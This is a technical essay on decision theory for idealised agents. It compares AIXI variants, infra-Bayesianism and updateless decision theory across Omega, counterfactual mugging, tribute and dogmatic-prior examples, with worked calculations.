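Reflective AIXI still refuses to pay Omega. One of its hypotheses can be a correct model of Omega, in which Omega responds to heads by running the agent's program on the tails history and pays the agent if that program would pay. But the program is a fixed part of the hypothesis. It doesn't change when the agent considers paying after tails, so paying only loses \$100. Choosing the whole policy in advance wouldn't help, because the copy Omega runs would be the same for every candidate policy.

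### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent might instead learn about the rest of the world from its own behaviour. Joint AIXI, introduced above as an evidential variant, treats actions and percepts as one sequence generated by one program. The weight of program $\nu$ after a history $h$ and a candidate action $a$ is

$$w(\nu \mid h a) = \frac{w(\nu)\, \nu(h a)}{\xi(h a)},$$

where $\nu(ha)$ includes the probability of the actions as well as the percepts. In ordinary AIXI, those action probabilities cancel because every environment faces the same policy. Here each program makes its own prediction of the agent, so they don't.

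Wyeth and Hutter had to analyse this agent as if an adversary picked its actions, because none of its hypotheses can generate those actions. They also describe a compromise, which is to extract each program's rule for percepts given actions and then let only the percepts change the weights. The resulting mixture gives every course of events at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, and the same holds for joint AIXI's mixture. They say this seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory while judging them by causal standards.

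Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, adds a reflective oracle to joint prediction and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. The agent is now in its own hypothesis class, so the standard learning theorems apply to its actions as well as its percepts. It chooses by

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\, a\Big],$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the discount weight for step $i$. Only the present action is chosen. The agent predicts its later actions, just as it predicts the weather.

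Predicting its own actions helps an agent if something can interfere with it. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its own actions and never predicts them, so it would keep returning to these rooms, expecting to behave properly next time. An agent that predicts its actions can learn that it malfunctions there and stay out.

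The same caution can go wrong. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't sure it would carry out the plan may never jump, and so never find out that it would have swum.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that chooses a complete plan compares 1 with 0.5 and jumps. A self-predicting agent jumps only if it assigns a probability above one half to swimming once it has jumped. The equivalence between choosing a plan in advance and choosing step by step therefore fails, even though nothing in this example reads the agent's policy. The backward induction behind the equivalence requires the agent to know, when it evaluates its first action, that it will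 choose well later, and self-reflective AIXI has to learn this.

Wyeth tried to prove that a little self-trust is enough to make an agent nearly optimal. The proposed theorem covers an agent that starts out giving a weight close to one to the true environment combined with its own policy. A note on the post now marks the theorem as "currently broken". The proof can underestimate the values of actions the agent wouldn't take. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair it but does not think the theorem is true as stated.

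The islands example shows how an agent could trust itself and still get stuck. Suppose it is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, and the rule is to stay. When it considers jumping, it conditions on an action that the rule never takes, which eliminates the 99% hypothesis and leaves the other 1%. If the hypotheses in that 1% mostly predict drowning, jumping looks bad, so the agent's rule is indeed to stay.

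Wyeth was following up on Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI also chooses one action at a time, but it keeps separate mixtures for its policy and its environment. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle this separation makes little difference, because each agent's mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other's mixture gives it.

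Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI under two assumptions. The first is that its true policy is in its hypothesis class, which reflective oracles can guarantee. The second is roughly that the agent predicts its own behaviour not much worse for actions it avoids than for those it takes. Wyeth objects that this practically assumes the conclusion.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the assumption can fail even with a universal prior. For any fixed number of planning steps, there are a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include the true world. The problem disappears if the planning horizon grows without limit as the agent ages.

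### Cooperation between similar agents

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also have hypotheses about complete "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. They choose actions by conditioning on them, so they may treat an action as evidence about similar agents.

The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. The agents care only about the current round, so neither can gain by building a reputation. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy of itself, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from a known prior.

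Cooperating with a copy gives the agent 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. Cooperating with an independent player loses 1 whatever that player does, because the agent gets 2 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of 1 if the other defects. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

If $\alpha$ is below one half, both agents begin by defecting. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects $k$ times in a row against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the odds in favour of a copy are

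$$\alpha : (1-\alpha)\, m_k,$$

since a copy was bound to make the same moves, and an independent player only happened to. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95/2^k$. After three rounds the odds are 0.1 to 0.152, and after four they are 0.1 to 0.098. The agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. But if permanent defectors made up 20% of the prior instead of 5%, the second number could never fall below 0.18, and the agents would defect forever.

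Whether they cooperate therefore depends on the prior. The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large $\alpha$. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that complexity takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. The paper also proves that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, and that this link is arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment. The theorem doesn't determine how much probability an agent will assign to a particular opponent being a copy.

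A more general theorem covers repeated games in which the agents see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent then does what is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choice relates to the others', and its observations fit those beliefs almost perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection and mutual cooperation can both be such equilibria, though mutual cooperation is never a Nash equilibrium.

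The theorem is much less informative about general environments, where agents must also learn their rewards. There, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For instance, an agent that believed any departure from its policy would bring disaster would never collect the evidence to correct that belief.

An agent that keeps itself separate from its environment, as AIXI does, can also learn to cooperate in the repeated dilemma if its prior gives enough weight to an environment that copies its latest action. It would then believe that its cooperation causes the other player's cooperation, which is false if the other player is a separate agent moving at the same time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* prefers the evidential explanation because a world with two identical agents is simple, while a special copying environment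 is harder to justify.

The paper uses reflective oracles to keep these agents in their own hypothesis class, and offers the reflective universal inductor as an alternative. The inductor is an oracle that answers queries about the predictions of a single universal mixture, whose hypotheses may consult the same oracle. It doesn't redistribute the probability lost to programs that never halt, so it stays closer to Solomonoff's original theory. But all agents must share one prior and can make only a limited number of queries before each action. They can't plan perfectly over an infinite future, though their plans can approach perfect planning over time.

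These agents are still not updateless, because they condition on the coin landing tails as well as on the action they are considering. They therefore still refuse to pay Omega. The paper leaves out functional decision theory and policy-level evidential theory, which could recommend paying, because they are hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

### Updating without dropping the other branches

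Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism in a series of posts beginning in 2020. The theory starts from the idea that the real world is too complex to be in any agent's hypothesis class, so it allows incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis may be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst.

In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, where each member is a scaled distribution $\lambda\mu$ with an offset $b$, the value of a policy with return $f$ under hypothesis $\Psi$ is

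$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{(\lambda\mu,\, b)\, \in\, \Psi} \big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b\big).$$

(The general definition uses an infimum, in case the set has no lowest value.) An agent with probabilities for several hypotheses can average over them. If it has no basis for such probabilities, a case known as Knightian uncertainty, it pools the hypotheses into one larger set and plans for the worst case in that set. The hypothesis $\Psi$ may also depend on the policy, which lets it represent a predictor.

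In Grünwald and Halpern's coin example, the second toss comes up heads with probability $q$ if the first was heads and $1-q$ if it was tails, where $q$ is unknown. The agent plans to take a ticket that pays 10 if the second toss is heads. After seeing the first toss, it abandons this plan and settles for a sure 4 because it judges by the worst case. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this change by keeping the value of the excluded branches in the offset.

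Now suppose the first toss comes up heads. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the factor of one half for reaching this branch, and adds $5(1-q)$ for the ticket it would have taken after tails:

$$\text{ticket: } \; \min_q \big(5q + 5(1-q)\big) = 5, \qquad \text{sure 4: } \; \min_q \big(2 + 5(1-q)\big) = 2.$$

The agent takes the ticket, as planned. Normalising doubles both numbers, so their order doesn't change. The worst case no longer shifts after the observation, because a value of $q$ that makes the ticket bad in this branch makes it good in the other.

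The agent still has to find the best plan at the start. If it had planned to take the 4 after tails, the offset would be 2 whatever $q$ is. After heads, the ticket would then score 2 and the sure 4 would score 4, so the agent would keep the worse plan of always taking the 4.

Aryal and colleagues published the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner in May 2026. For a finite problem, the program needs to store only the corners of each set, since the worst case is always at a corner. It then picks the policy with the best worst case from a list of candidates. As a check, the researchers gave it a single ordinary distribution in four problems with two slot machines, and its behaviour exactly matched a standard Bayesian agent's.

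In the Newcomb game described earlier, the researchers varied the predictor's accuracy from 0.5, where one-boxing earns 5 and two-boxing earns 6, to 1, where one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 1. They averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent chose correctly in this game and also found the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, some of which require randomising.

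These tests didn't exercise the new update rule, because the agent knew each game in full. It had nothing to update and no uncertainty over which to take a worst case. It succeeded by comparing policies, as any updateless agent with the same information would. The implementation covers only problems whose state doesn't change, and the researchers did not test it on counterfactual mugging.

The worst-case rule did matter in an experiment with traps. One of two slot machines pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world the better machine also sometimes costs 1,000, which never happens in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which machine was better, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table had a prior for both and always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected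 reward an agent lost compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one in the risky worlds and far better in the safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but when 99% of worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

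## What does commitment to a universal prior cost once predictors are allowed?

In updateless evaluation, a hypothesis keeps its prior weight even after an observation rules it out. In an action-dependent environment this doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the refuted hypothesis adds the same amount to the expected value of every continuation. But if the hypothesis describes a predictor, that amount can depend on what the agent does now. The agent may then keep giving up reward to do better in a world it knows isn't the actual one.

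### Paying tribute to a refuted hypothesis

Suppose the agent's prior gives weight 0.001 to a world with a red sky and 0.999 to worlds with a blue one. In the red-sky world, a king predicts what the agent would have done under a blue sky. He gives it \$1,000,000 if it would have burned a certain sum as a tribute. The agent sees a blue sky, so it knows that nobody will ever reward it for burning money.

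If the tribute is $c$ dollars, the two policies have prior values

$$\text{pay: } \; 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.999\,c, \qquad \text{refuse: } \; 0.$$

Paying is better for any tribute below 1,000/0.999, or about \$1,001. An updateless agent burns any tribute below that amount, and an updating agent burns nothing.

The calculation has the same form as in counterfactual mugging, but there a fair coin justified the even odds, whereas here the 0.001 reflects only the agent's initial ignorance. Suppose the tribute is \$500. A policy of paying gains about \$500 in expectation under the agent's own prior. If a better prior would have given the red sky a weight of 0.0001, the same policy loses about \$400 in expectation under that prior. This error stops mattering to an updating agent as soon as it sees the sky.

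In general, let the refuted hypothesis have weight $w$ and offer a prize $G$, and let the present history have prior probability $P(h)$. The updateless agent pays if

$$c < \frac{w\,G}{P(h)}.$$

Long histories have small probabilities, so the limit could become very high. Suppose the agent also watches ten fair coin tosses under the blue sky, and the king cares about only one of the 1,024 possible sequences. If that sequence comes up, the limit is about \$1,025,000, more than the prize. A simplicity prior offsets this, because a program that singles out one sequence of ten tosses usually needs about ten extra bits to describe it. Those bits divide the program's weight by about 1,024 and bring the limit back to roughly \$1,001.

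A universal mixture also contains kings who reward refusal. If one of them offers the same prize and has weight 0.0008, the limit falls to about \$200. The two kings' effects would cancel exactly only if their weights were equal, and those weights depend on the programming language used to define the prior.

### When an updateless agent still uses evidence

An updateless agent acts as if it had updated on its evidence when its choice has a negligible effect on both the probability of each possible observation and the utility in the branches it is not in (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

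Their example is a mugging with a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely at first, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the same coin. On heads, it asks for \$10, and on tails, it pays \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose all 18 practice tosses land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 19/20.

In version A, Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those 18 heads. On average, paying gains 100 × 0.05 = \$5 and costs 10 × 0.95 = \$9.50, so the updateless agent refuses. Paying would be better if the probability of heads were below 10/11.

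In version B, Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen in the practice tosses, and pays with the probability that the agent would have handed over the \$10. Paying after 18 heads now also earns money in worlds where the practice tosses went differently. Because the coin is fair on average, paying after any given practice result adds that result's probability times \$50 to the gain and at most its probability times \$10 to the cost. The agent therefore hands over the \$10 whatever it saw. Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent uses a piece of evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning uses it.

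### Can an updateless agent learn?

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with a repeated mugging. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for \$100 every week from then on. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent \$10,000 for each week in which it would have paid the \$100 after tails. If money keeps its value and the agent discounts later weeks, repetition multiplies the gains and the costs by the same factor, so an agent that pays once should pay forever. After 100 weeks, it has paid \$10,000 because of a toss whose result it has known since the first week.

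Demski expects many readers to become uneasy at this point, and then replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. The branch in which Omega pays is now mathematically impossible. AIXI could not be unsure about such a digit, because it has unlimited computing power and each program in its mixture has a definite output. An agent with limited computing power has to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't done. The best-known model of such an agent is a logical inductor. According to Demski and colleagues, its early beliefs "can be almost anything", so a commitment based on them would be almost arbitrary.

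The repeated mugging mostly persuades people who already share the intuition. Demski's second example, Lizard World, concerns the prior. Suppose an agent initially thought it was equally likely to live on Earth or among lizards who admire updating and reward any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. The agent then finds itself on Earth and meets Omega. A policy of paying is worth \$4,950 on Earth, so the agent refuses if the lizards' reward is larger than that. If Lizard World had a prior weight of only 0.001, the lizards would have to offer about \$4.9 million.

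The usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior affects the choice. This is easy to stipulate in a puzzle, where the prior contains only Omega and a coin. An agent that has to discover what world it lives in needs a broad prior, which includes many worlds like the lizards'. Demski argues that such an agent will probably fail to learn, since imaginary lizards will keep influencing its actions. The same problem would affect UDT-AIXI, whose mixture contains every program that can call the policy.

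Demski proposes a requirement called Eventual Learning. At time $t$, the agent ranks policies by the beliefs it had at an earlier time $f(t)$, which increases without limit. If $f(t) = t/2$, an agent that sees the blue sky at step 10 stops paying tribute at step 20. At step 100, it still pays Omega over a coin that it saw land at step 60, because it uses its beliefs from step 50. In the endless mugging, it eventually stops paying.

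Demski does not insist that every rational agent meet this requirement, and the post includes an imagined objection to it. The objection is that an updateless agent gives up reward on its own branch only when it has a good reason, and Eventual Learning requires it to ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior, so a "prior reason" is not necessarily a good one.

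Demski and colleagues have sketched a proof, still missing in 2024, that an updateless agent would not want to rewrite its own decision theory. The proof covers agents that choose their whole policy at once, and it assumes that the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The agent judges its policy by its own prior throughout, so the result holds even if that prior leads it to burn \$1,001 for an imaginary king.

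Another way to allow learning is to keep the updateless rule but restrict the prior so that no branch can depend on another forever. The objector calls this delusional unless reality has the same restriction, and Demski concedes that it may not. In a comment on Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy says that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. Kosoy compares the problem to that of irreversible mistakes, where an agent that is careful to avoid them must rely on its prior and so cannot discover every opportunity. Kosoy prefers to keep the prior for questions about physics and to learn about logic.

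### Revising the prior instead of updating it

The open-minded approach started from a narrower problem, which Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe in *Open-minded updatelessness*: an agent commits to a policy and then thinks of a possibility it had never considered. A closed-minded agent keeps its plan, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

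Their example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves before Alice does. If Alice's policy is always to dare, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, and Alice gets 0. If she would swerve when the predictor dares, the predictor dares and she gets −1. Alice plans to dare, but then she sees the predictor dare and realizes that some predictors may be crazy and always dare. If she dares against a crazy predictor, they crash and she gets −10. If the revised prior probability of a crazy predictor is $p$, the expected payoff is $-10p$ for daring and −1 for swerving, so Alice should swerve if $p$ is above 0.1.

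A normal predictor can exploit this. It dares so that Alice will think of a crazy predictor, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues prove that no rule can both always avoid such exploitation and always follow the policy that is best under the revised prior. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

A universal mixture contains every computable hypothesis, so an agent that uses one never encounters a computable world it had left out. The agent could only come to think that its prior gave those hypotheses the wrong weights. Macé and colleagues mention better principles for setting priors as a possible reason for revision, but they do not work out that case.

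Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a specific rule for limiting the influence of any one hypothesis. The rule treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent follows the policy an updating agent would choose. Otherwise, it considers only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than this fallback, and picks the one that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over it.

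In the motivating example, an AI is unsure whether people value rainbows or puppies. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the AI will soon find out which is true. Filling a world with the valued thing is worth 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. If the value under each hypothesis depends only on what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true, the best policy to choose in advance is to wait for the answer and then make whichever thing people value, for an expected value of 95. Always making rainbows has an expected value of only 50.

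Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, people care as much about what the AI would do in the other world as about what it does in their own. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 on average, while adapting to the evidence is still worth 95, so an ordinary updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski's bargaining rule prevents this because always making rainbows is worth 0 under the puppy hypothesis, while the fallback is worth 90. One commenter objects that making rainbows is the right answer if people really are indifferent between worlds in this way.

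In the tribute example, the agent keeps to the fallback of refusing, because paying would benefit the red-sky hypothesis at the expense of the blue-sky one. Whether it pays Omega depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying only causes a loss under tails, so the agent refuses. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, a policy of paying has an expected gain of \$4,950 under it, so the agent pays.

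The fallback matters as much as the division. In an earlier sketch, Demski gave the agent \$500 and five offers from Omega on one toss, and maximised the product of the agent's final wealth on the two branches, with a fallback of \$0 on each. The best plan was to pay twice, which gave 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, compared with 6,100,000 for paying three times. If the fallback were instead to refuse and keep the \$500, the agent on the tails branch would never agree to pay.

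The bargaining rule achieves nothing when applied to a full universal mixture. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. This is because the class contains, for any policy, environments that reward it and punish other policies. Every departure from the updating policy therefore does worse under some hypothesis, so the agent stays with the fallback. Demski acknowledges the problem with opposed hypotheses and suggests bargaining only within a coalition chosen to include the true human values. That requires deciding which hypotheses to admit, which is again a choice of prior.

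### Commitments made in ignorance

Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that updateless decision theory takes consistency too far. A strict updateless agent keeps every commitment it would have made at some earlier time. Wyeth asked updateless decision theorists how early that time should be and found that they disagree. The strongest version uses a time before the agent existed, in case others examined its design when deciding whether to create it. From that standpoint, the agent knows nothing about the universe except what it can work out by pure reason.

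Wyeth says this would "massively amplify any problems with the agent's prior". People who start with different but reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, so an updating agent can tolerate some initial error, while an agent committed to its first prior cannot. If the agent is also updateless about mathematics, as Dai's version is, one early mathematical mistake can leave it with a bad strategy forever.

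Wyeth's alternative is to choose a policy using everything the agent knows now. Such an agent commits to paying Omega if it expects a toss tomorrow, but not if it has already seen the toss. The follow-up post *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* compares updatelessness to a tax on the agent in this universe for a hypothetical benefit elsewhere. It recommends building agents that update at least until they know more than we do.

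### Dogmatic priors

Defenders of updateless decision theory can reply that every Bayesian agent depends on its prior. An updating agent that is sure it will be rewarded in the afterlife for never eating apples will never eat one, however long it lives. Leike and Hutter show how strongly AIXI's behavior can depend on its prior.

They take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment $\nu$ that enforces it. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. They call this outcome hell, and combine the two environments in a new mixture:

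$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict its percepts equally well, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ remains at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a deviation is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

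AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, so it will follow any such policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum. In a task that pays 1 for each bit predicted correctly, it could keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though random guessing would get half of them right. The programming language behind this prior need not look strange, because programs from an ordinary language need at most seven extra bits to run in it, but Leike and Hutter still consider it unnatural.

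The dogmatic agent and the tribute payer both lose reward because of the probabilities their priors assign to histories they are not in, and a better prior would prevent both losses. Nothing the dogmatic agent has seen is evidence against hell, and if hell were real, obeying would be the right choice. The tribute payer, however, has already observed that the red-sky hypothesis is false.

Suppose a fault makes the dogmatic agent deviate from $\pi$ once, and it receives a positive reward. The environment $\nu$ gave this percept probability zero, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ drops to zero and its threat no longer constrains the agent. The same would be true of an updateless agent with the same prior, because $\nu$ is action-dependent and the equivalence holds. Suppose instead that the punishment is in the other branch, so that under a red sky the king ruins any agent that would have departed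 from $\pi$ under a blue one. No reward the agent receives under the blue sky can weaken this threat, because the punishment happens only under a red sky.

The remedies differ for the same reason. Leike and Hutter point out that extra exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior. BayesExp, an agent that explores in this way, comes close to the best achievable value on average over time in every computable environment, although it has to try actions that it expects to bring very low reward. Exploration cannot help the agent that pays tribute, because it already has all the evidence it needs.

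The reply is therefore right that updating does not make a bad prior safe. But the two kinds of agent are not equally vulnerable to one, because evidence can correct many of an updating agent's errors, while an updateless agent keeps those that link one branch to another.

### From when should the agent commit?

We can use the tribute example to compare the possible standpoints. Suppose the agent's designers give it data about the world when they create it, and this data lowers the weight of the red-sky hypothesis from 0.001 to 0.00001. The agent then looks at the sky. In the last two columns, we assume that nothing else in the prior, such as a world of lizards, affects the choice about Omega.

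| Commits from | Largest tribute | Omega's coin, result already seen | Omega's coin, toss still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare universal prior | About \$1,001 | Pays | Pays |
| Its creation, with the designers' data | About \$10 | Pays if it saw the result after its creation | Pays |
| Now | Nothing | Refuses | Pays |

An agent that chooses its policy from a later standpoint avoids more of the prior's errors but gives up more of the gains from being predictable. The size of that loss depends on when the predictors make their forecasts. An agent that commits from now on loses nothing to predictors that will examine it tomorrow, but it does lose to a predictor that examined its design before building it and would have built only an agent that keeps commitments from before its creation.

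Wyeth also warns that an agent that can rewrite itself freely may start doing so as soon as it is switched on, when it knows almost nothing. In the example, an agent with no data from its designers would write a promise to burn up to \$1,001 into its own program before it had looked at the sky. Wyeth proposes not letting a new agent modify itself unless its makers can safely undo the changes and restart it.
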